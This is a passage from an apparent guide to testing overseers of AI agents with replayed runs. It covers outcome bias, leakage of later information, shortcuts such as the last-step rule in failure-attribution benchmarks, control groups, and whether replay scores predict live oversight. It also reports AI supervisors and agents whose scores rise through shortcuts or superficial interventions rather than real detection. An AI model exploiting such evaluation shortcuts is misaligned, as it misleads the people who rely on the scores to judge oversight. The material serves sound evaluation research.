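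The bias can also decide whether someone passes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest pass. The same reasoning scored 6.26 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. Supervisors marked each case again after writing feedback, but this chance to reflect did not significantly change their scores.

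Repeated exposure may make things worse. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on medical training with simulated patients, warns that instructors who run the same case many times find it increasingly hard to recall how it looked the first time. Someone who has replayed the refund run 50 times is in the same position.

Since instructions to ignore the outcome don't work well, it is better to keep the outcome from people who don't need it:

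- Someone who has seen the run only up to the cut point should write the probes. A colleague who knows the ending can then supply the correct answers to the predictions.
- Graders should first record what an overseer objected to and whether they wanted to stop the agent, without knowing whether the run failed. Someone else can then compare that record with the answer key. Otherwise, "something about the policy looks off" will seem perceptive in a failing run and fussy in a sound one.
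- Overseers should commit to their answers before learning how the run ended. If the tester reveals the overpayment and then asks "had you noticed?", too many people may sincerely say yes.

Reviewers who investigate complaints are an exception, because in their job they already know that something went wrong. A test for them can therefore reveal the outcome. It then measures how well they diagnose a problem, so the tester should not compare their scores with those of people who had to notice the problem unaided.

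### Later information in an earlier view

Researchers who test AI forecasters have a similar problem. Waiting for real events takes months, so they often ask about past events and try to show the model only what was available beforehand. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

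The leaks made the forecaster look far better. El Lahib and colleagues tested an AI model on 93 yes-or-no questions for which the search had found at least one page with the answer. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score (the one-event version) was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked heavily, it scored 0.11. The same model had also rated the pages for leaks, so some of its misreadings may have affected both the ratings and the forecasts. But its ratings mostly matched or came close to people's on a sample of 134 pages.

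El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get in, and each has a counterpart in a replay:

| Source of the leak | Example in forecasting | Counterpart in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Updated pages | A missile database from 2017 had entries up to 2023 | The customer's live order record already includes the $40 payment |
| Related content | A 2016 article had a link beside it about a 2023 missile launch | The log viewer has a panel of "related incidents" |
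| Wrong dates | A page "last updated" in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023 | Someone edited a policy without changing its date |
| Missing information | A history of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war | A list of corrected refunds omits this customer |

Filtering by date can't reliably stop these leaks, because the dates may be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved at the time instead. For a replay, the tester should save copies of the policies, order records and anything else the overseer can open at the time the agent runs, then build the display from those copies.

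The choice of documents can leak the future even when every document is old. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked highly, probably because the search engine's rankings reflected people's interest in it since the pandemic. An AI-written summary of a run can also leak later events. A summariser that has read the whole refund run may describe step 9 as "chooses between two late-delivery policies", whereas one that has read only the first 20 steps might write "searches the documents". Both descriptions are accurate, but the first points to the mistake. Any summary, step title or highlighting in a replay should therefore be based only on the log up to the cut point.

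A question can also reveal its answer because the tester can already score it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The question was fair then, but a forecaster who knows that it is now 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could confirm a yes until 2026. Similarly, suppose a tester asks whether the customer will dispute the refund within 90 days, and the overseer knows that the run is only a month old. The overseer can infer that the answer is yes, because the tester couldn't yet have confirmed a no. Testers can prevent this leak by using a question only once they could have confirmed any of its possible answers.

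People who write questions after the event also tend to ask about things that happened, which hints at the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one collection based on news reports correctly. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. "Will the agent e-mail the customer a figure of $40?" has the same flaw. The collection also included altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues still considered most of the questions too specific. It is safer to write the prediction probes before looking at the ending, and to use the same wording for sound runs.

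### Answers from position alone

Some benchmarks that ask an AI model to name the step at which a failed run went wrong show how far a leak can raise a score. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of customer-service failures, the last-step rule matched 67% to 96% of the labels without using the run's contents, and it beat every method they tested that did use them. On the set where the rule matched 96%, their own method, which used the agent's internal activity, scored 12%.

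The last-step rule works because the agent gave up in most of these runs, and by convention the label marked the point where it gave up, at or near the end. In another set, where 15 of the 47 agent failures involved a harmful change to the database, the rule was right only 15% of the time.

The methods that read the run also did poorly partly because they misunderstood what counted as the decisive step. One AI judge scored 41% on the set where the last-step rule scored 88%. When Naagarajan and Streif explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, the judge scored 85%. Human overseers need the same explanation, or their scores will partly depend on whether they and the tester mean the same thing by "went wrong".

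The best rule differs between collections, so a tester has to try several. *RecordRoute* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing failed runs, reports that naming the last step was right 29% of the time on one benchmark, Who&When Pro, and only about 2% and 1% of the time on two others. Naming the first step did better on Who&When Pro, at 35%. Naagarajan and Streif score "always first", "always middle" and "always last", choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, and measure it on the other half. They then report how much better a method does than that rule.

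Scoring by re-execution weakens the shortcut. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every failed run, the corrections raised the agent's success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when the model could choose any step. Even with the step fixed, the model had to read the run to decide what the agent should do instead.

Planting errors in runs can leave other traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text-based game. The benchmark's creators had planted an error in each run by adding an instruction at one step, then let the agent continue. In 310 runs (99.7%), the planted error was at the last step with any reasoning text, so picking that step identified the error. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified it 58.8% of the time.

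When Xu and Gao trained small AI models on these runs, the models scored almost 100%. The researchers then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text and left the error in place. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. People could also learn to rely on a clue like the empty fields. If every planted policy in a company's practice runs has slightly different formatting, staff may improve from one session to the next by spotting the formatting, and the training will appear to have worked.

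Planted and natural failures should therefore be scored separately. In another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier that could see only one step at a time. Both were right on 50.3% of failures overall. On planted errors, the classifier was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 48.1%. On natural errors, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the classifier 20.0%. The overall score alone would suggest that reading the whole run doesn't help.

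### Recognising the agent

One strong agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced most of Canale and Soulis's sound runs and none of the failures. The AI supervisors did not know which agent had produced a run, but they might have recognised the agent by its style. A supervisor could then have scored well by trusting Qwen and distrusting the other agents.

Canale and Soulis tested this with the sound runs. A supervisor using the shortcut should raise more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes, because it would expect those agents to fail. The researchers added six more successes by the weaker agents, which four of the five supervisors judged. The result was the opposite of what the shortcut predicts:

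| Agent that produced the sound run | Judgements | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents | 59 | 5 (8%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 16 (18%) |

The order of the five supervisors also stayed the same when Qwen's runs were left out. This is fairly good evidence against the shortcut, but the difference between 8% and 18% is only a rough estimate. The 149 judgements cover only 31 runs, and GPT-6 Luna alone raised 7 of the 16 false alarms on Qwen's runs. Without Luna, the rates are 7% and 13%. Canale and Soulis have not tested a set with equal numbers of failures and successes from each agent.

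The result may not carry over to people. The AI supervisors never learned how any run ended, so they had little chance to discover which agent failed most. A person who sees the correct answers after each of 30 replays could work it out by the tenth. Matching the agents is the best protection, and withholding feedback until the end of the session also helps.

### Control groups

A tester can't anticipate every leak, so the test needs control groups who see only part of the run or none of it. People in these groups should do the same job as the real participants, because refund staff can guess more about refunds than outsiders can. The tester should assign people to groups at random and pay them the same, and each person should see a given run in only one form.

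The **no-log group** gets the agent's instructions, the questions and the answer options, but not the log. If its members score well above chance, people can guess the answers from the questions themselves or from general knowledge.

**Metadata only.** This group also sees the run's length and times, the file name and any displayed agent name, but none of the messages or results. Any gain over the no-log group comes from these clues.

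**Shuffled log.** People get every step in random order, without step numbers or times. They may still be able to say which policy the agent opened. If they can also predict the agent's next action as well as people who read the log in order, the prediction probes don't depend on following the run in order.

**Mismatched log.** This group sees a different attempt by the same agent at the same task, perhaps one in which it opened the newer policy and proposed $16. The tester scores their answers against the original run. Careful readers should get the policy questions "wrong", because their log supports different answers. If they still choose the older policy, something other than the log is leading them to it.

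Xu and Gao's experiment suggests a more precise version, in which the tester changes only the suspected clue. If the tester suspects run length, they can add uneventful pages of orders to a sound run and see whether more people object. Such edits can create new leaks. After Sun and colleagues deleted requirements from a task's instructions, they checked that the remaining text still made sense and did not reveal what was missing. In the refund run, changing the policy at step 9 would require changing every later calculation, so a second real attempt is usually easier to use than an edited one.

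A program can score simple guessing rules without any participants, such as always objecting, always picking the longest option, always rejecting the figure on the payment screen, or always naming the last step. If any of these rules does well, the tester should change the mix of runs or the answer options.

An AI model can be a cheap first no-log reader, but its training data may include a public run. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, supposedly the last date it covers, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, described a meeting in November 2023 when its instructions gave a later cutoff, although it may have inferred the date from earlier news. A model's release date is a firm limit unless the developer later updates the model or its instructions, so a run recorded after that date is safer.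 People should repeat the check because they notice different clues.

### When people without the log score 55%

Suppose a tester gives the nine refund probes to 40 employees who read the run's log and 40 who see no log. The readers score 70% and the no-log group scores 55%. Blind guessing would give only 20%, so without the no-log group, the tester might conclude that the readers were well aware of the run.

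In fact, the log added only 15 points. The correction for guessing, with 55% as the chance of being right without the log, gives:

(0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.33

By this estimate, readers who followed the run got a third of the answers that they could not have got without it. The estimate would have been 63% with blind guessing as the baseline. The 15-point gap is also uncertain. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points, and other runs might give a different result.

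Suppose also that a metadata-only group scores 56%. Run length and file names are then probably not the main problem, so the tester looks at the individual questions:

| Probe | No log | Readers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the refund rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Result of the policy search | 65% | 70% | 5 |
| Account that will receive the money | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| Amount still owed | 25% | 60% | 35 |
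| Whether the rate applies | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| What else needs putting right | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Next action after paying | 75% | 85% | 10 |
| Customer's total at the end | 25% | 60% | 35 |
| Next amount if the agent reads the newer policy | 35% | 60% | 25 |

Five probes account for most of the leak: the rate's source, the search result, the account, whether the rate applies, and the next action. On these, the no-log group averages 72% and readers average 76%. On the other four probes, the no-log group averages 34% and readers average 63%.

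The three policy questions leak because their options mention an "older" and a "newer" policy. Anyone taking a test about mistakes will suspect that the agent used the older one. Changing the wording won't help much, since the policies differ mainly in their dates. A better remedy is to add a sound run in which the newer policy has not yet taken effect and the older one is correct. Someone who always blames the older policy will then be wrong half the time.

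The account question is easy to guess because agents usually pay the right customer, so the test needs a run in which the agent confuses the two people with the same name. Most people can also guess that an e-mail follows a payment, so the tester should drop the question about that step or move it to a less predictable moment.

Subtracting the no-log score can't replace these repairs. The subtraction is accurate only if readers who don't know an answer guess as well as people who have no log, but a reader who trusts a misleading agent report may do worse. It also doesn't show which readers knew the answer and which relied on the clue. The readers' score may well fall after the repairs. If they then get 65% and a new no-log group gets 35%, their score is lower, but the gain from reading has doubled to 30 points.

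A no-log score above chance doesn't always require a repair. Refund staff may already know that most late orders get a small percentage refunded, and no question about refunds can stop them from using that knowledge. But on the questions meant to measure awareness, people who follow the run must still score much higher than people without the log.

### Fresh runs and retired probes

Leaks also develop over time, as participants talk and recordings circulate. Leaked runs are easier to replace in a simulated environment. Canale and Soulis's shop can generate new customers, orders and policies from a different starting number, so nobody can have memorised the run. But the same traps recur, and someone who has taken the test before may check for a second policy by habit. That habit is useful at work, but it will raise scores on this kind of failure more than on others. Test designers therefore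 need to add new kinds of failure as well as new names and amounts.

Each new version of the test can mix some runs from the previous version with fresh ones of similar difficulty. If new participants score higher on the old runs than on the fresh ones, the old answers have probably spread. Repeating the no-log check is more direct. If people without the log used to score 35% on a run and a similar group now scores 50%, the new group is getting answers from somewhere else.

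The tester should then stop scoring that run. It can still be useful in training, where an instructor can reveal the newer policy and show staff where in the search results they could have found it.

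## Whether scores predict good oversight

Replay scores are worth collecting only if people who score well also oversee agents well at work, which testers call predictive validity. No one yet has a figure for replayed agent runs, so the closest evidence comes from aviation and driving research and from two recent studies of people and AI models supervising agents.

### What counts as good oversight

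The tester first has to decide what the scores should predict. In the refund run, an overseer who notices the newer policy at step 58 is too late, because the agent paid at step 57. Someone who blocks the payment but has the agent pay $24 has caught one error and missed the earlier refund. And someone who spends ten minutes checking every refund may cost the retailer more than the errors would. A measure of live oversight therefore needs four parts:

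- the share of faulty runs in which the overseer objects before the harm is done
- the share of those objections that lead to the right result
- the share of sound runs that the overseer wrongly stops
- the time all this takes

Suppose two overseers each handle 200 payments, 10 of them wrong. A cautious overseer catches eight of the wrong payments and blocks 40 correct ones. A relaxed overseer catches six and blocks four. If a missed error costs $24 and blocking a correct payment costs $5 in staff time and delay, the cautious overseer's mistakes cost $248 and the relaxed overseer's cost $116. The cautious overseer is better only if a missed error costs more than $90.

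Canale and Soulis included a penalty of this kind in their test of AI supervisors, deducting five points for every intervention. The five supervisors ranked the same with a deduction of 0, 10 or 20 points. But false alarms did almost no damage in the simulated shop, because the agent usually finished the task correctly anyway. A real customer whose refund is blocked may complain or leave.

Finding a fault and correcting it also need separate scores. Thirteen AI models diagnosed the shop's failed runs, and Canale and Soulis ranked them by how often they chose the same step as most of the other models, and separately by how much their corrections helped. The two rankings correlated at only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for agreement, at 87% of the runs, but eighth for how much its corrections helped. The 13 models were too close for their exact order to mean much, but the result is still a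 reason to test what an overseer would do about a fault, rather than only asking where the run went wrong.

### How closely awareness tracks performance

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten ways of measuring awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. At that correlation, if both scores follow bell curves, a person with above-average awareness has a 58% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

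Bakdash and colleagues also estimated that individual correlations could plausibly vary widely around the average, from −0.15 to 0.60. Across that range, the more aware person's chance of performing better would go from 45%, slightly worse than even odds, to 70%, compared with 58% at the average. The researchers concluded that changes which improve awareness may not noticeably improve performance.

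Endsley's 2021 review gave a much higher average of 0.46, mainly because it included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers behind Endsley's figure. Endsley had left out about half of the 241 correlations those papers reported, and including them all lowered the average to 0.29.

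Filtering inflates an average because small studies can reach significance only with large correlations. The typical study in this set had 24 people, and at that size a positive correlation has to be at least 0.34 to pass the usual one-sided test. Every fully significant result from a study of that size therefore had to exceed the unfiltered average.

Endsley also reported that 89% of studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance. But a study counted as a full success if even one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. If a study tests three such correlations, the typical number, and the tests are independent, its chance of detecting at least one is about 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. We would therefore expect a high success rate even if the relationship is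 modest.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, still cite the 0.46. They object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. The objection is reasonable because knowing the customer's name is unlikely to help an overseer catch an outdated policy, and including such pairs lowers the average. But Endsley's review used the results to determine which pairs were relevant. A fairer test would pair each kind of question with an outcome before anyone sees the data. A more recent review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies and again found a moderate positive relationship between awareness and performance.

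Endsley's broader defence is that awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. On this view, awareness is necessary but not sufficient, so a modest correlation between awareness and performance is unsurprising. Suppose half of all overseers notice the newer policy, 40% of those who notice it stop the payment, and nobody else does. Awareness is then necessary for stopping the payment, but the correlation between noticing and stopping is only 0.5. If only 20% of those who notice stop the payment, the correlation falls to 0.33.

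So an average of 0.26 can't refute the claim that awareness is necessary. Finding a substantial number of people who stop faulty payments for good reasons but get the relevant probes wrong would be evidence against it. Researchers can count these people in a replay test, because it records their decisions separately from their probe answers.

### The charge of circularity

For three decades, critics have argued that situational awareness is a weak theory because it can accommodate any correlation. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of something that happens between people and their surroundings, but objected to treating awareness as an object inside a person's head that causes good performance. He called this kind of explanation "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" because researchers can end up presenting awareness as the cause of itself.

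Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a similar argument against several popular ideas in the field, with complacency as their main example. They argued that such ideas relabel a phenomenon instead of breaking it into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. The explanation "The overseer approved the refund because they lost awareness" has all three faults if the approval is the only evidence of the loss.

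Endsley and Sasangohar think Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Thomas Sheridan thoroughly answered this critique in 2008. The charge that no evidence could count against the idea does seem too strong when researchers ask questions with fixed answers. The average that Bakdash and colleagues found could have been zero, which would have been a serious problem for the theory.

However, a study of whether replay scores predict oversight can easily become circular again. If the tester takes both the replay score and the oversight score from the refund run, someone who happens to know the company's policies will do well on both, and the correlation will be weak evidence about other runs. If supervisors see people's test scores before rating their live work, the ratings may just repeat the scores. And if the tester decides afterwards which probes were relevant, they can find a correlation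 in almost any data. The tester therefore needs to use different runs for the replay test and the live sessions, have the live work graded by people who don't know the test scores, and write down the main comparison in advance.

### Precedents in air traffic control and driving

A test can predict performance and still be unnecessary if a test that is easier to give predicts it equally well. Durso and two co-authors examined this in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006). They took three performance measures from a simple simulation that the US Federal Aviation Administration used to select air traffic controllers. They first predicted people's results from tests of intelligence, working memory, spatial memory and personality, among others, then added the awareness scores. The awareness scores improved the predictions, but only when they came from SPAM,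 which leaves the display visible while people answer questions.

This is encouraging for replay tests because it suggests awareness scores can capture something that general ability tests miss. But the performance measures also came from a simulation, so the result doesn't show how well the scores predict a controller's work with real aircraft. SPAM's advantage may also depend on its speed measure, which is much less useful with a long log than with a radar screen.

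Driving researchers can check test scores against crash records. In Queensland, Australia, new drivers took a video test in which they had to respond quickly to developing hazards. In 2015, Mark Horswill, Andrew Hill and Mark Wetton reported that those who failed were 25% more likely than those who passed to crash while driving during the following year, after allowing for age, sex and amount of driving. The plausible range was wide, from 6% to 48%.

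A 25% difference in crash risk matters across thousands of drivers but is little help in predicting whether any one of them will crash. Suppose that half the drivers fail the test, and that 4% of those who pass and 5% of those who fail crash within a year. The correlation between failing and crashing is then only about 0.02, even though the difference in risk is real. Serious agent errors may be similarly rare. A company that waits for real incidents to validate its test would need a huge number of overseers, so it's better to plant faults.

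David Crundall's version of the hazard test is closer to a replay that stops as a hazard begins to develop, when the driver has to say what happens next. Crundall reported in 2016 that experienced drivers did better on it than novices. In 2020, Horswill and colleagues found that scores on a new test of this kind were also associated with drivers' crash involvement.

Durso and colleagues also describe earlier work on chess, in which understanding the current position distinguished novices from better players, but it took questions about what would come next to distinguish intermediate players from masters. This supports including predictions in a replay test, particularly for experienced overseers. The traffic findings may not carry over to oversight, though, because a traffic hazard develops within seconds and in full view, while an overseer at step 57 has to connect the payment with a search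 from step 9.

### Catching faults in an agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues studied people doing a task closer to real oversight. Their 36 participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects in a coding agent's work (39%). In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

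The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

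In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, the participant never checked a risk specific to the task. In five more, they checked the wrong risk. In another five, they had the evidence but misread it, and in the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A replay test is well suited to identifying people who misread evidence. It's less clear whether it can identify people who wouldn't think of the right check, because an overseer watching a recording can't try a new input. However, participants could have found these defects by reading the code carefully, so following the work may still have helped.

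The participants didn't take an awareness test, so the study can't show whether replay scores would have predicted who fixed the defects. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. To be useful for predicting oversight, a replay test would have to improve on predictions from a single question about programming skill.

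Canale and Soulis have the only direct comparison between judging recorded failures and overseeing the same runs as they unfold, but their overseers were AI models. When a model diagnosed a run afterwards, it saw the whole log and knew that the run had failed. As a live supervisor, it saw only the steps so far and didn't know how the run would end. The scores are the improvement in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, on the same 62 failing runs:

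| AI model | Diagnosing afterwards | Overseeing live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's difference was statistically significant, but 62 runs may be too few to detect a gap of several points in the other three models. Gemini ranked first in both roles, while the order of the three models below it was reversed.

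Sol's lower score seems to come from when it intervened and what it did. In 40% of the runs, it intervened earlier live than it later recommended. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent can still misapply the right policy after reading it. Having fewer places to intervene doesn't seem to explain the lower score. Live supervisors could act only before an irreversible action, but Sol also chose such a step in 90% of its later diagnoses.

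A human overseer could show the same pattern by asking the agent at step 12 to "check the policies" and then paying less attention. This would earn full credit in a replay that ends at the first objection, because nobody sees what the agent does afterwards. But one model out of four is limited evidence, and people may have different weaknesses.

### Why a replay may mislead

Replay tests usually contain far more faults than real work, so a sensible overseer objects more readily in the test. Suppose the overseer has a d′ of 1.1 and a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When half the runs are faulty, an overseer using the best threshold catches over 99% of faults and stops 94% of sound runs. When one run in 20 is faulty, the overseer catches about 49% of faults and stops 13% of sound runs. A company that looked only at the share of faults caught in the test would therefore expect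 overseers to catch about twice the share they catch in real work.

People's suspicion also seems to fade quickly when things go well. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so the true effect may be much smaller. If the effect is real, a replay test in which every other run is faulty keeps people more careful than their ordinary work does.

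A failure can also do more harm when automation has taken over more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply to critics who doubted that the effect applies in complex real workplaces. They describe more automation as improving performance and reducing workload while it works as intended, but leading to a greater loss when it fails. A replay can't show whether staff who handle part of each refund themselves would cope better when the agent fails, because the overseer in a replay never does any of the refund work.

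Replay tests may miss the effects of fatigue and competing work, because a session may last an hour, while a shift lasts eight and includes other tasks. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles during an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. If everyone lost the same amount, replay scores would be too high but would still rank people correctly. The ranking changes if some people cope with interruptions much better than others, and a test without interruptions can't show who they are.

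**Stakes.** One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks "felt low stakes", so it didn't seem worth putting in as much effort. But another, after seeing the results of the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but people who expect traps are probably more careful than they would be in their ordinary work.

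**Investigating and intervening.** At work, an overseer who is unsure about the refund can ask the agent which policy it used, open the policy or phone a colleague. A person who is good at this may score poorly on a replay that doesn't allow it. Someone else may answer every probe correctly but hesitate to interrupt a real agent, or make a correction that doesn't help.

Even small differences in the information available can change the result. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army study, people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an AI agent suggested route changes. The researchers recorded when people accepted wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones, and how they answered awareness questions. When people had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its advice uncritically,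 but adding further, ambiguous information undid some of the benefit. In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect. Similarly, a display that explains the agent's choice of policy might seem very helpful in a replay that leaves out the company's policy database, but make no difference to staff who have the database open all day.

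### Designing a validation study

The most convincing check is to give overseers the replay test, wait a few weeks, and then observe them supervising live agents with planted faults. The live sessions should be at their usual desks, with their usual interruptions, and some should be late in a shift. To plant a fault, the tester can, for example, make the search tool list an outdated policy first. A separate system should hold every payment until the session ends, so that a missed error costs nobody money. Overseers should know that planted faults will occur during the month, but not when.

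Everyone who takes the replay test should go on to the live sessions, including those who score badly. If the company lets only the top half continue, a correlation of 0.27 will shrink to about 0.17 because the remaining people's scores are too similar. A separate group should do the live sessions without taking the test. If they catch fewer faults than the people who took it, the test has worked as training, and its scores no longer show how untested staff would perform.

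The size of the study depends on how consistent both measures are. Random error in either one hides part of the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the live measure)

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.5, the replay test has a reliability of 0.6, and the live measure has a reliability of 0.5. The expected observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27. This is close to Bakdash and colleagues' average, so unreliable measures may explain some of the weak relationships in their data. However, these reliabilities are invented, and the true relationship may simply be weak.

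For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r with the usual two-sided test, the number of overseers needed is approximately:

n = (2.8 ÷ arctanh r)² + 3

With r = 0.27, that comes to about 100 overseers. A study with 24 people, the typical size in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined, would probably miss a correlation that small, which might lead a company to drop a useful test.

A live reliability of 0.5 is also harder to reach than it may seem. Dissanayake and colleagues' published counts imply that, of the 35 participants with results for both of their silent defects, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. Chance alone would have produced about five who fixed both. The correlation between the two results is about 0.11, so catching one fault says very little about whether the same person will catch another. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere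 from below zero to about 0.4, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. But if 0.11 is roughly right, the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much more planted faults would help:

| Planted faults per overseer | Reliability of the live measure | Expected correlation | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 470 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 155 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 75 |

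Eight faults per person seems a sensible minimum. If the tester plants a fault in one run in 20, each overseer must supervise 160 runs, which takes nearly 11 hours at four minutes a run. Planting a fault in one run in 10 halves the time but makes the sessions less like ordinary work. The tester could use the higher rate for most overseers and the lower rate for a smaller group, to see whether the extra faults make people more suspicious.

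The main result should be the correlation between replay scores and live d′, with false alarms, useful corrections and time reported beside it. A statistically significant correlation would still leave a lot of uncertainty about its size. If 100 overseers produce a correlation of 0.27, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.44. Narrowing the margin to about ±0.1 would take around 330 overseers.

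Correcting the correlation for error in both measures would overstate how well the test scores predict good oversight. A company has to make decisions with the scores it has, including their errors, so the tester should correct only for error in the live measure. In the example above, that gives 0.39 instead of 0.5.

The tester should also check whether replay scores add anything to what the company already knows. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-rated programming skill correlated at 0.34 with fixing silent defects. If a company's measure of job knowledge also correlated at 0.34 with live oversight, it would account for 11.6% of the variation in live oversight. Adding replay scores that correlate at 0.27 with live oversight and 0.5 with job knowledge would raise this to 12.9%. A study would need more than 500 overseers to detect so small an improvement. Replay scores would add much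 more if they measured something largely separate from job knowledge, so the tester has good reason to prefer probes about the particular run over probes that a knowledgeable person can answer without it.

Replay scores that predict which people will oversee well may not predict which display will help them, so a company that uses replays to choose a display needs to test that separately. It can randomly assign half of the 100 overseers to each display and keep them on it for both the replay test and the live sessions. If the display with better replay scores also leads to better live oversight, the company has some reason to trust the next replay comparison. With 50 people per display, though, the study can reliably detect only large live differences, of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Having each overseer work live with both displays, in random order, would make smaller differences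 detectable but require twice as many live sessions.
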